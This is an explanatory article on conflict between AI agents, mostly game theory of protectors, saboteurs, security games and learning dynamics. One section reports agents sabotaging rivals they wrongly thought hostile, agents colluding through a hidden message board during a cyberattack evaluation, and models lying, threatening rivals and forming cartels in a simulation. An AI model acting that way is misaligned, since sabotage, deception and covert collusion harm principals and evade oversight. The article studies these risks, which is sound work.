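# Conflict between AI agents: protection, sabotage, truce and collusion

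## What it means for AI agents to work against each other

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that observe their surroundings and act on them in pursuit of a goal, with little human direction. Companies have begun using them in shared codebases, markets and other places where agents with different goals meet. Sometimes one agent undoes another's work, by accident or on purpose. Researchers study such cases with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and increasingly with experiments on the agents themselves.

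A small example with three parties has most of the important features of conflict between agents. A person keeps money in two accounts, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. Each night, an agent working for her can guard one account, and another agent trying to take the money can attack one. An attack empties the account unless it is guarded. Neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own. The person refills the accounts each morning, so every night starts from the same position.

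The agent on the person's side is the protector. Its opponent is the saboteur, which means any agent that acts to make another agent's task fail. The person is the protector's principal, the party it acts for. A principal can also be a company or a government, and the saboteur may have its own principal, such as a thief.

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing. "Guard the large account every night" is a strategy, and so is "toss a coin every evening". The coin toss is a mixed strategy: it fixes the probabilities and leaves the choice itself to chance, so the opponent cannot predict it. A payoff is a number stating how good an outcome is for one party, by that party's own goals. If the protector counts the person's losses as its own, and the saboteur cares only about what it takes, the payoffs for one night look like this, with the protector's first:

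| | Saboteur attacks the large account | Saboteur attacks the small account |
|---|---|---|
| Protector guards the large account | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Protector guards the small account | −3, +3 | 0, 0 |

An agent's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other side. If the saboteur always attacks the large account, the protector's best response is to guard it. But if the protector always guards the large account, the saboteur's best response is to take the 1 from the small one. The protector's best response to that is to guard the small account, the saboteur's is to go back to the large one, and the cycle repeats. For any pair of fixed choices, one of the two agents would do better to switch.

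In a Nash equilibrium, no party can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The game with the two accounts therefore has one too, in which both agents choose at random, but not with 50-50 odds.

The person being protected has no moves in the table, and her interests are represented only through the protector's payoffs. This makes the strong assumption that the protector's payoffs match her interests. A protector that could gain something for itself might leave an account open in return for a share of what the other agent takes, and the two agents would then no longer be real opponents.

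### When a deal can help both sides

The two payoffs in every cell of the table add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game. Whatever the saboteur gains, the protector loses, so no agreement could leave both better off. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) gives the usual way of sorting games by their rewards. In a cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function. In a zero-sum game, their rewards sum to zero. In a mixed-motive game, their rewards are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed, and each agent has reasons both to cooperate and to compete.

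A small change turns the two-account example into a mixed-motive game. Suppose that guarding and attacking each use computing time, which lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5, and that either agent may do nothing for a night. If the protector guards the account that the saboteur attacks, both get −0.5. If both do nothing, both get 0, so they share an interest in avoiding a blocked attack. Their interests still conflict, because a protector that does nothing while the saboteur attacks can lose 3, while the saboteur gains 2.5.

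*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites a taxonomy of games by Robinson and Goforth in which the vast majority leave some room for cooperation and pure conflict is rare. Hammond, Chan and colleagues go further in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), holding that virtually all real-world strategic interactions of interest are mixed-motive. A count of possible games cannot establish that, because agents may face some games more often than others, and people deliberately design some contests, such as chess, to be zero-sum. The claim is still plausible, because fighting nearly always causes some loss, and if both sides could avoid that loss, the game is not zero-sum.

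Agents can also behave as if a game were zero-sum when it is not. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents began with all-out competition, then gradually learned from one another's feedback to cooperate and formed a kind of social contract. They would have had no reason to cooperate if the game had been zero-sum, so hostile behavior is poor evidence that agents have no mutually beneficial deal available.

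### Where the opposition comes from

The simplest reason for one agent to work against another is that someone told it to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests this case. A listening agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts reported to it, and one of them was set to lie at a fixed rate, so the conflict did not come from a grievance or a misunderstanding. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the liar lied more often, the routing accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while that of the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

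Agents can also work against each other when no one has given a harmful order. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model the task of moving a server program from Python to another language, but assigned each copy a different language. All three worked on the same machine, and at first none knew about the others. Each task was harmless, but they could not all succeed.

All the models that Anthropic tested then quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. The assumption was false, at least at the start, because the other agents were following their own instructions. In some runs the agents worked this out and stopped. It's hard to say how much of the fighting the false belief caused, because the tasks really did conflict and put the agents in each other's way. An experiment with compatible tasks and misleading signs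 of hostility would separate the two causes.

The same distinctions apply to the person with two accounts. Her saboteur might be a thief's program ordered to steal, a creditor's agent with a lawful instruction to collect from the accounts that the protector has instructions to preserve, or the bank's security software, which mistakes the protector's nightly logins for a break-in and locks it out. She may lose the use of her money in all three cases, but the remedies differ. She needs better protection against the thief's program. A bargain with the creditor is possible, as is an appeal to the two principals who gave the conflicting instructions. The security software might stop blocking the protector as soon as it has proof of the protector's identity.

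The protector sees only what its opponent does, and an honest agent with a clashing task may act just as a thief would. Either would send a message saying "I mean no harm." If the protector believes every such message, it is easy to rob, but if it believes none, it will fight opponents it could have settled with.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Until recently, few catalogues of AI risk covered multi-agent risks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 existing frameworks and found such risks in 7% of them. This figure measures how much attention the risks received, not how dangerous they are.

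The most thorough classification is by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. Conflict is when agents with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is when agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete or to check one another.

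Agents can miscoordinate without ill will or conflicting interests. Hammond and colleagues trained two models to make way for emergency vehicles, one on American rules, under which drivers move to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without the special training.

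Hammond and colleagues define conflict more technically, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that does not lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A war counts, because both sides would have preferred the same settlement without the destruction. An overfished lake also counts. The original game of the two accounts does not, because it is zero-sum, and every outcome of a zero-sum game lies on the Pareto frontier. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this and note that other writers use the word differently. In ordinary usage a thief and a guard are in conflict, and that usage is more convenient for a subject that includes both kinds of game.

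Hammond and colleagues accept that AI agents could help reduce conflict by searching through more possible compromises than people can, monitoring agreements, or acting as mediators. But they worry about who will adopt agents and why. The selfish incentives behind a conflict also push each party to seek an advantage through AI, and delegating the conflict to agents could then make the fighting faster and larger in scale. Making each agent loyal to its principal doesn't solve this, because if the principals' interests diverge, loyal agents will continue the conflict on their behalf.

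Hammond and colleagues see the danger in three areas. The first is social dilemmas, in which what is best for each agent is bad for all. For example, an assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town and let its user decide later, which is convenient for that user but ruinous if everyone does it. They cite GovSim, a test in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of 15 models, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. The second area is military. In a simulation with eight AI-run states, all five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. The third is coercion, where agents that can break into other systems could use that ability to make threats.

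The structural argument seems to me stronger than the examples. The GovSim and military results both date from 2024, several model generations ago, and come from simulations with no real stakes. The point about coercion is a projection from models' growing skill at cyberattacks.

 The argument about incentives is sturdier than the examples, since it does not depend on how any particular model behaves.

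Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals differ from the outcome people want and more capable agents may produce worse results.

Developers cannot simply train against one failure at a time. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) applies the three categories to recent events and finds that measures against one can encourage another. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that should have worked independently coordinated through a hidden message board while attacking the company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that training agents to serve as subordinates of other agents was an important reason they deferred to one another. Anthropic instead trained its Claude models to resist hostile agents.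 After that training, they began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in a simulated business contest, although business-specific training also played a part.

### Three meanings of "stable"

In game theory, a fight or an agreement between agents can be stable in three different senses. It is stable in Nash's sense if no single party gains by deviating from it. It is dynamically stable if agents that keep adapting to one another return to it after a small disturbance. It is stable against groups if no set of parties can deviate together so that all of them gain, a condition that Robert Aumann introduced in 1959 as strong Nash equilibrium.

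Two oncoming drivers who each choose the left or right side of the road at even odds are in a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't dynamically stable. If one driver starts to favour the left even slightly, the other does best to drive on the left every time. When two agents are each better off sabotaging the other whatever the other does, their fight is dynamically stable, because they will return to it after any brief lapse. But it fails the group test if both would gain by stopping together. The random equilibrium of the two accounts passes the group test, since no joint move can help both agents in a zero-sum game, but agents that keep adjusting to each other's latest choices may circle around it and never settle.

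The group test also depends on who counts as a party. If the protector has payoffs of its own, it and the saboteur may both gain from a deal that empties the person's accounts. That deal can be stable in every sense between the two agents, and the person has no move that would break it.

Players who keep adjusting their strategies do not always reach a Nash equilibrium, although game theorists have often defended the concept by arguing informally that they eventually will. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some games, no deterministic adjustment rule that stays put at the equilibria will bring the players to equilibrium from every starting point. The main example is a peculiar game with infinitely many equilibria joined in a ring. A converging rule does exist for games without such peculiarities, but the paper's method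 for constructing it requires finding an equilibrium first, which can be intractable in large games.

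## Guarding against an attacker when one side's gain is the other's loss

The game of the two accounts, worth 3 and 1, is small enough to solve by hand. Each agent can exploit any fixed choice by the other, so both have to randomise, and solving the game means finding the probabilities they should use.

### Solving the game

Let p be the probability that the protector guards the large account. If the saboteur attacks that account, it finds it unguarded with probability 1 − p and takes 3(1 − p) on average. An attack on the small account succeeds whenever the protector is at the large one, so it yields p on average. If one of these numbers is higher, the saboteur will choose that account every night, and the protector should shift some of its guarding there. The protector can do no better than to make them equal:

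3(1 − p) = p, so p = 3/4.

The table compares this with some simpler rules.

| How the protector guards | Average loss if the saboteur attacks the large account | Average loss if the saboteur attacks the small account | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the large account | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the small account | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Large account with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

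A fair coin does worse than always guarding the large account. Unpredictability only helps with the right odds.

We can find the saboteur's odds the same way. Let q be the probability that the saboteur attacks the large account. The protector loses 1 − q on average if it guards the large account and 3q if it guards the small one. These losses are equal when q = 1/4, where each is again 3/4. So in equilibrium the protector guards the large account three nights out of four, and the saboteur attacks the small account just as often.

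The thief mostly attacks the small account because the protector usually guards the large one. An attack on the large account succeeds one time in four and brings 3, while an attack on the small account succeeds three times in four and brings 1, so both are worth 3/4 to the thief on average. This makes the thief willing to attack the small account, but the protector's possible losses determine how often it does so. The protector loses three times as much from an attack on the large account when it is unguarded as from one on the small account, so it is indifferent between guarding the two only if the thief attacks the small one three times as often. If the thief attacked the large account any more often, the protector would do best to guard it every night.

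Over sixteen nights the person can expect nine thefts from the small account, one from the large account and six blocked attacks. The large account has few thefts because the protector guards it so heavily. Spending more time on the small account because of this record would be a mistake. If the protector split its nights evenly, the saboteur would switch to the large account, and the average loss would double from 0.75 to 1.5.

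For accounts worth a and b, the protector guards the first with probability a/(a + b), the saboteur attacks it with probability b/(a + b), and the average loss is ab/(a + b). If the large account grew from 3 to 9, the protector would guard it nine nights in ten, and the average loss would rise only from 0.75 to 0.9. The average loss stays below 1 however large that account becomes, because guarding it every night would limit the loss to 1, the value of the small account.

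### What the minimax theorem guarantees

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a solution of this kind. Write L(x, y) for the protector's average loss when it uses the mixed strategy x and the saboteur uses the mixed strategy y. The minimax theorem states that

min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y).

On the left side of the equation, the protector picks its odds first and the saboteur responds knowing them. On the right, the saboteur goes first. The order matters when choices are fixed, because a protector that has to reveal its account first loses 1, but it loses nothing if the saboteur has to reveal its target first. When both can randomise, going second gives no advantage, and both sides of the equation equal the same number, called the value of the game, which is 3/4 for the two accounts.

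This guarantees that the saboteur takes no more than 3/4 on average, as long as it cannot see or predict each night's draw. The guarantee holds even if the saboteur knows the odds, and whether it is brilliant, erratic or bluffing, so the protector doesn't need to work out what the saboteur is thinking.

The guarantee covers only the average loss, and on one night in sixteen the equilibrium still costs the person the full 3. It also depends on correct numbers. If the large account holds 6 and the protector still uses the odds for 3, a saboteur that knows this can take an average of 1.5 a night. And the protector gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. Against a thief that attacks the large account every night, the equilibrium strategy loses 0.75 on average, while always guarding the large account would lose nothing. The protector could try to exploit such a habit, but a clever thief might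 fake the habit for a week and then take the small account. The theorem doesn't establish whether agents that adjust their play in this way ever settle at the equilibrium odds.

### Committing in public

In a zero-sum game, a protector neither gains nor loses by announcing its odds. When the two sides' interests only partly clash, an announcement can help the protector a lot, provided that it is a commitment, meaning a choice that the other side can see and the protector cannot take back. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits first and the other (the follower) then responds.

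Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a small example in 2006. The leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

One can read this game as an inspection. The leader either skips the inspection (Up) or carries it out (Down), and the follower either cheats (Left) or complies (Right). Inspecting costs the leader 1 whatever the follower does. The follower prefers to cheat if the leader doesn't inspect and to comply if it does. The leader gains 2 from compliance whether it inspects or not.

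Suppose first that both choose at the same time. The leader gets 1 more by skipping the inspection, whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it cheats, and the leader gets 2. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is a poor result for the leader, which would accept the loss of 1 from inspecting if that made the follower comply.

If the leader publicly promises to inspect every time, the follower complies and the leader gets 3. The leader does better by promising to inspect half the time. The follower then expects 0.5 from either action, and if it complies, the leader gets 3 when it inspects and 4 when it doesn't, an average of 3.5. This assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, but the leader can do almost as well without that assumption. If it inspects 51% of the time, compliance is strictly better for the follower and the leader still averages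 3.49.

The promise is hard to keep. Once the follower has decided to comply, the inspection is a waste, and the leader would like to skip it. If the follower expects the leader to skip it, the follower cheats and the leader's payoff falls back to 2. The leader therefore gets the extra 1.5 only if it cannot change its mind.

Being able to commit is generally an advantage. According to *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), the equilibrium payoffs of a leader, the player who commits first, are at least as high, taken as a set, as its payoffs in Nash equilibrium. The leader can always commit to its part of a Nash equilibrium, so going first carries little risk. This holds only if the leader can commit to odds rather than to a single choice. A protector that publicly commits to guarding one account does worse than one that keeps its choice secret. The person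 with two accounts would lose 1 every night instead of 0.75.

### Security games

A protector often doesn't know whether the saboteur has studied its routine. If the saboteur has, the protector should choose its odds as a Stackelberg leader would. Otherwise, the Nash odds look more appropriate. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) works out when the two recommendations agree. In its model, a defender has a limited number of guards and an attacker chooses a target. Guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two sides may value the targets quite differently, so the game need not be zero-sum.

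The first result is that the defender's odds of guarding each target in a Nash equilibrium depend only on the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the attacker values three targets equally, and catching the attacker is worth 1 to the defender at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. In equilibrium, the defender still guards each target a third of the time, because any other split leaves some target less guarded than the rest and the attacker goes there. The defender's own payoffs affect how often the attacker chooses each target.

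Korzhyk and colleagues show that if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group, every optimal commitment is also a Nash strategy. The defender can therefore use the same odds whether or not the attacker is watching. This condition holds in the common case where each guard protects one target at a time, for which they give a formula. If a successful attack on a target brings the attacker v and a blocked attack brings 0, the defender guards that target with probability 1 − E/v when v is greater than E, and otherwise leaves it unguarded. E is the attacker's average gain, and is set so that the probabilities add up to the number of guards.

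With the two accounts this gives E = 3/4, as before. If the person opens a third account worth 1, the protector should guard the large account with probability 5/7 and each small one with probability 1/7, and the average loss rises to 6/7. If the third account is worth only 0.5, the protector can leave it unguarded every night, because the thief already makes 0.75 on average from the other two.

The same odds can produce very different results, depending on whether the attacker has seen them. Suppose the small account holds the person's rent money, so losing it costs her 10, although the thief still gets only 1. The thief's payoffs have not changed, so the protector's equilibrium odds stay at 3/4 and 1/4. If the two choose without observing each other, the thief's equilibrium probability of attacking the rent account becomes 3/13, and the person loses about 2.3 a night on average.

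The protector can do far better with almost the same odds if it commits to them in public. Suppose it guards the large account 74% of the time and the rent account 26%. An attack on the large account then brings the thief 0.78, and an attack on the rent account brings 0.74. A thief that knows these odds always attacks the large account, which the person can better afford to lose, and she loses 0.78 a night.

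The two recommendations differ when guards cannot choose their targets freely. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, for example, puts armed officers on flights, and they have to fly tours that return them to their starting point. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard who can cover either a first pair of targets or a second pair, and an attacker who cares only about the first. In Nash equilibrium, the guard covers the first pair all the time, and the attacker hits the target in that pair that the defender most wants to save, leaving the defender with a payoff of −2. If the defender instead visibly covers the first pair only half the time, and spends the rest on targets the attacker doesn't care about, the other target in the first pair becomes just as attractive to the attacker. The defender hardly minds an attack there and ends up with 9.5.

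A marshal could in principle get around the restriction by flying some legs of the tour as an ordinary passenger. As the paper points out, the marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on those legs, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

An attacker that can hit several targets at once causes the same kind of split. In another of the paper's examples, the defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker can hit two of them. The defender loses 11 if the first target is hit unguarded and 10 if it is hit guarded, so a guard there saves only 1 once an attack comes. Each of the other two targets loses the defender 3 if hit unguarded and nothing if hit guarded. In Nash equilibrium, the attacker always hits the first target, the guard never covers it, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. If the defender instead commits to guarding the first target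 two thirds of the time, it can divert both attacks to the other targets and lose only 5 on average. The attacker has to know about the guard for this to work, because the guard helps by deterring an attack on the first target.

Korzhyk and colleagues found in experiments that restrictions on how guards combine targets almost never made the optimal commitment differ from a Nash strategy, but that allowing several attacks at once did so in a relatively large number of games.

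Los Angeles International Airport deployed ARMOR, a program built on a Stackelberg game, to decide where police should set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and which terminals dog teams should patrol. Each checkpoint or team covers one place, so the commitment odds and the Nash odds are the same here. The deployment shows that a security force can work with randomised schedules, but it provides much less evidence about whether attackers behave as the model assumes.

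Attackers may not know the defender's odds. Surveillance takes resources, and some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to see. Even when a measure is visible, an attacker learns the odds slowly, because a week of watching shows only seven daily draws. Attackers may also not choose their best response, and the defender rarely knows exactly what they want. Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems, but note that the Nash model has problems too. An attacker who cannot observe the defender's odds has to deduce them, which requires knowing the defender's payoffs.

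A protector can lose far more than it expects if it wrongly assumes that the thief will optimise. If it commits to guarding the rent account 26% of the time and the other account 74%, it loses 0.78 a night to a thief that observes these odds and optimises. But if the thief goes for the rent account out of ignorance or spite, the person loses 7.4 a night. A cautious protector could guard the rent account with probability 10/13 and lose about 2.3 a night whatever the thief did. In the zero-sum game the protector doesn't face this choice, because the odds that limit the thief's gain also limit the person's loss. When the gain and the loss differ, the protector has to decide how far to rely on the thief to act in its own interest. Here it would need to be quite confident of that before giving up the strategy that limits the loss to 2.3.

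### When everyone is moving

In a security game, the targets stay still and each side makes a single choice, whereas in a differential game the opponents move continuously and respond to each other. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) traces the study of differential games to the mathematician Rufus Isaacs. In his best-known problem, a fast but clumsy driver tries to run over a slow but nimble pedestrian. An early problem that included a protector was how to defend a ship against a torpedo with a counter-weapon.

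The standard version of this problem today is the target-attacker-defender game. An attacker, such as a missile, chases a target, such as an aircraft, while a defending missile tries to hit the attacker first. The target chooses its own moves and works with the defender as a team.

*Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* (Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter, 2015) solves the game under strong assumptions. The target, attacker and defender move on a flat plane at constant speeds and can turn instantly. The attacker is faster than the target, since otherwise the target could outrun it, and the defender is as fast as the attacker. The defender can stop the attacker only by hitting it exactly. Everyone knows all the positions and speeds. The game is zero-sum. If the defender succeeds, the payoff is the distance between target and attacker at that moment, which the target and defender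 try to maximize and the attacker tries to minimize.

The solution starts from the perpendicular bisector of the line between attacker and defender, where every point is equally far from both. Because the two are equally fast, each can reach any point on its own side before the other. A target that starts on the defender's side can always escape, while one that starts on the attacker's side has to cross the bisector before the attacker catches it. With best play, all three travel in straight lines toward the same point on the bisector, where the defender meets the attacker.

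Whether the target gets across in time depends on its speed. The critical speed, as a fraction of the attacker's, is

(distance from target to defender − distance from target to attacker) / distance from defender to attacker.

If the defender is at −1 on a line, the target at +0.5 and the attacker at +1, the target is 1.5 from the defender and 0.5 from the attacker. The defender and attacker are 2 apart, so the critical speed is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, or half the attacker's speed. The bisector crosses the line at 0, which the attacker and the defender both reach after one unit of time at speed 1. The target has only half as far to go, so at half the speed it arrives at the same moment.

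At speed 0.6 the target crosses in time, and is already at −0.1 when the defender hits the attacker at 0. If the target's speed is 0.4, the attacker catches it at about +0.17, while the defender is still a third of a unit away. The target can be slower and still escape if it starts further from the line, because the attacker then starts further away from it. If it starts 1 above the line and still 0.5 to the right of the bisector, it needs only about 34% of the attacker's speed.

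A faster defender makes it easier for the target to escape. *Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender* (Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter, 2015) replaces the bisector with a circle enclosing the attacker's starting position. The defender can reach any point outside this circle before the attacker does. If the defender in the example is twice as fast as the attacker, they meet at +1/3 after two thirds of a unit of time. The target only has to get from 0.5 to 1/3 in that time, so it needs a quarter of the attacker's speed, which is half what it needs when the defender and attacker are equally fast.

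*The Complete Differential Game of Active Target Defense* by Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter (2020) shows that the attacker always beats a slower defender, wherever the attacker, defender and target start, because it can steer around any slower agent that has to hit it exactly. But this result depends on the requirement of an exact hit. In *Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* by Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defenders only have to get within a capture radius of an attacker. They also outnumber the attackers and are stationed in a ring around a target that doesn't move. In simulations, these defenders intercept attackers faster than themselves. Being in the right place beforehand can therefore make up for a lack of speed, at least when the defenders know what they have to protect and there are enough of them.

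Garcia and colleagues show that an attacker that always heads straight for the target can lose from a starting position from which it could have won. An earlier published solution had recommended that strategy. The attacker has to account for the defender's path as well as the target's, much as the thief has to consider where the protector is likely to stand.

### Persuasion, mistaken identity and side deals

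The two sides cannot talk in any of these games. In a zero-sum game, neither side has any reason to tell the other something useful, and a protector that draws its account in private and ignores every message keeps its guarantee. But an AI agent built on a language model receives messages as text, just as it receives its instructions, so a saboteur may be able to persuade it to open the account. The minimax theorem does not cover that move because it is not in the payoff table.

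In these games, everyone also knows who the attacker is. Weintraub and colleagues describe separate work on games with incomplete information, which Isaacs called "the most vital area for future research." Most of the work they list concerns delayed, noisy or partial knowledge of positions, such as a pursuer that can measure only the direction of its quarry. Not knowing whether the other party is an enemy is a different problem. Suppose the protector sees someone opening the large account and cannot tell whether it is the thief or the account's owner. If the owner loses 1 when wrongly locked out and 3 when a thief gets in, the protector should block the visitor only when the chance of a thief is above 1/4. For the small account, the threshold is 1/2. The equilibrium odds for guarding don't include this trade-off, because every visitor in that game is a thief.

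Finally, the basic models leave out payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, extend commitment games so that the leader can also promise payments that depend on the outcome. Such promises could help the person with two accounts if attacks waste resources. If each attack costs the thief 0.5 in computing time, then at the equilibrium odds she loses 0.75 a night but the thief nets only 0.25. If she could commit to paying 0.5 for every night without an attack, and the thief could not take the money and attack anyway, both would be better off by 0.25 a night.

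If the protector cares about its own income, the thief could also offer it 1 a night to leave the large account open. If the protector accepted, the person would lose 3 every night, four times as much as when the two agents were fighting.

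## Whether opponents that keep adapting settle down

The protector's three-in-four chance of guarding the large account on a given night was calculated from known payoffs. A real protector may not know what the accounts are worth to the thief. It adjusts its choices after seeing their results, and the thief does the same. Two agents learning this way can circle the equilibrium forever or drift away from it.

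### Learning that leads away from the solution

In one of the simplest games with this problem, one agent chooses a number x, another chooses a number y, and the first pays the second xy. Either number can be negative. The only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0, because anywhere else at least one agent could do better by changing its number.

Suppose each agent works out which direction would help it if the other number stayed put, and moves a little that way. This is a gradient step. If both agents move at the same moment with a step size of 0.1, then

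new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

The terms in xy cancel when we work out the new squared distance from the equilibrium:

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²).

Every step multiplies the agents' distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, so after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started. They circle the equilibrium, and each lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out. A smaller step size only slows this down. With a step size of 0.01, a lap takes 628 steps and still ends 3% further out.

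In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain the drift geometrically. If the agents adjusted continuously, they would travel around a circle and never get closer to its centre or further away. Agents that move in steps follow the tangent instead, which takes them outside the circle.

The result changes if the agents take turns. The second agent now sees the new x before it moves, so new y = y + 0.1(new x). Under this rule x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant, so the agents move around an ellipse that is almost a circle, neither spiraling outward nor reaching the equilibrium. Bailey and colleagues prove that two agents taking turns this way keep cycling in any two-player zero-sum game where the strategies have no upper or lower limits, provided the steps are not too large.

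A third rule, the optimistic update, does reach the equilibrium. Each agent doubles the latest slope and subtracts the previous one, so new x = x − 0.1(2y − previous y). If y has been rising, the first agent acts as if y will keep rising. This small correction turns the outward spiral into an inward one. The table shows all three rules after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, starting from x = 1, y = 0.

| Rule | Distance of the latest choices from equilibrium | Distance of the average choices from equilibrium |
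|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | 145 | 1.4 |
| They take turns | between 0.97 and 1.03 | less than 0.03 |
| Both move at once, optimistically | 0.006 | 0.01 |

### Good averages without settling

When the agents take turns, their average choices come close to the equilibrium, but their actual choices never do. Much of the older theory of learning in games is about such averages. It uses regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An agent has no regret if this difference, averaged over all rounds, shrinks to zero or below. When both sides of a zero-sum game have no regret, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

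*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) examines how such agents behave from day to day, using a large family of no-regret rules in continuous time. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action some probability, such as the game of the two accounts, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again, even if the agents use different rules from the family. The paper also shows that in zero-sum games generally, these rules can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomising, so they can't converge in the game of the two accounts.

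Real agents learn in steps, which makes it harder for them to settle down. Under a standard rule called multiplicative weights, an agent keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the payoff that action would have brought. Suppose the protector and the thief both use this rule with a step size of 0.1, and each learns every morning the average payoff that each of its two options would have brought. If their odds start slightly off the equilibrium, they circle it about once every 84 nights, and their distance from it doubles about every 250 nights.

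Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this drift occurs in general. The agents move away from equilibrium and toward the boundary, where they hardly ever use some of their actions. The drift occurs even with different step sizes for the two agents, shrinking steps or a mixture of learning rules. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends the result to agents that draw their actions at random and learn from what happens, which is closer to the situation of a thief that finds out each night whether the account was guarded.

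This may be less bad for the person with the accounts than it sounds. In the long run, a no-regret protector loses no more on average than it would have with the best fixed odds. Fixed odds of 3/4 and 1/4 lose 0.75 a night whatever the thief does, so the no-regret protector's average loss cannot stay above 0.75. The person still suffers long stretches of thefts from one account and then from the other, but she doesn't lose more on average.

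Guarding each account the right share of the time isn't enough to give her this protection. Suppose the protector guards the large account for thirty nights, then the small one for ten, and repeats. It guards the large account three quarters of the time, which is the right average. But a thief that notices the pattern takes 1 on each of the thirty nights and 3 on each of the ten. That makes 60 in forty nights, or 1.5 a night, twice the equilibrium loss. A no-regret protector would have changed course in response to its losses well before the thirtieth night.

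### What it takes to converge

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the optimistic correction also works for multiplicative weights. If a zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium, both agents start with equal probability on every action, and the steps are small enough, the agents' actual strategies converge to the equilibrium, not only their averages. A zero-sum game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range has a unique equilibrium with probability 1. The theorem doesn't conflict with the impossibility result of Milionis and colleagues, whose main example has infinitely many equilibria.

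The theorem doesn't specify how small the steps have to be, and convergence can be very slow. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) traced the delay to the smallest probability in the equilibrium, δ. When δ is small, the agents spend many rounds with some probability close to zero, where the optimistic correction has almost no effect. They proved a bound on the time needed that grows roughly like e^(1/δ), and showed that no better dependence on δ is possible in general. For accounts worth 3 and 1, δ is 1/4 and e^(1/δ) is about 55. If the large account grows to 9, δ falls to 1/10 and e^(1/δ) rises to about 22,000. These numbers describe how the worst case scales and don't predict a number of nights, but a protector that should rarely guard one of its accounts could wait a very long time for its odds to settle.

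The person cares more about her losses than about the odds, and the results on losses are a little better. In games with two actions on each side, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the total the two agents could gain by switching strategies falls to roughly 1/√T at some point in the first T rounds, however small δ is. But it may not stay that low. For any given number of rounds, earlier work had found a game in which this total is large in the last round.

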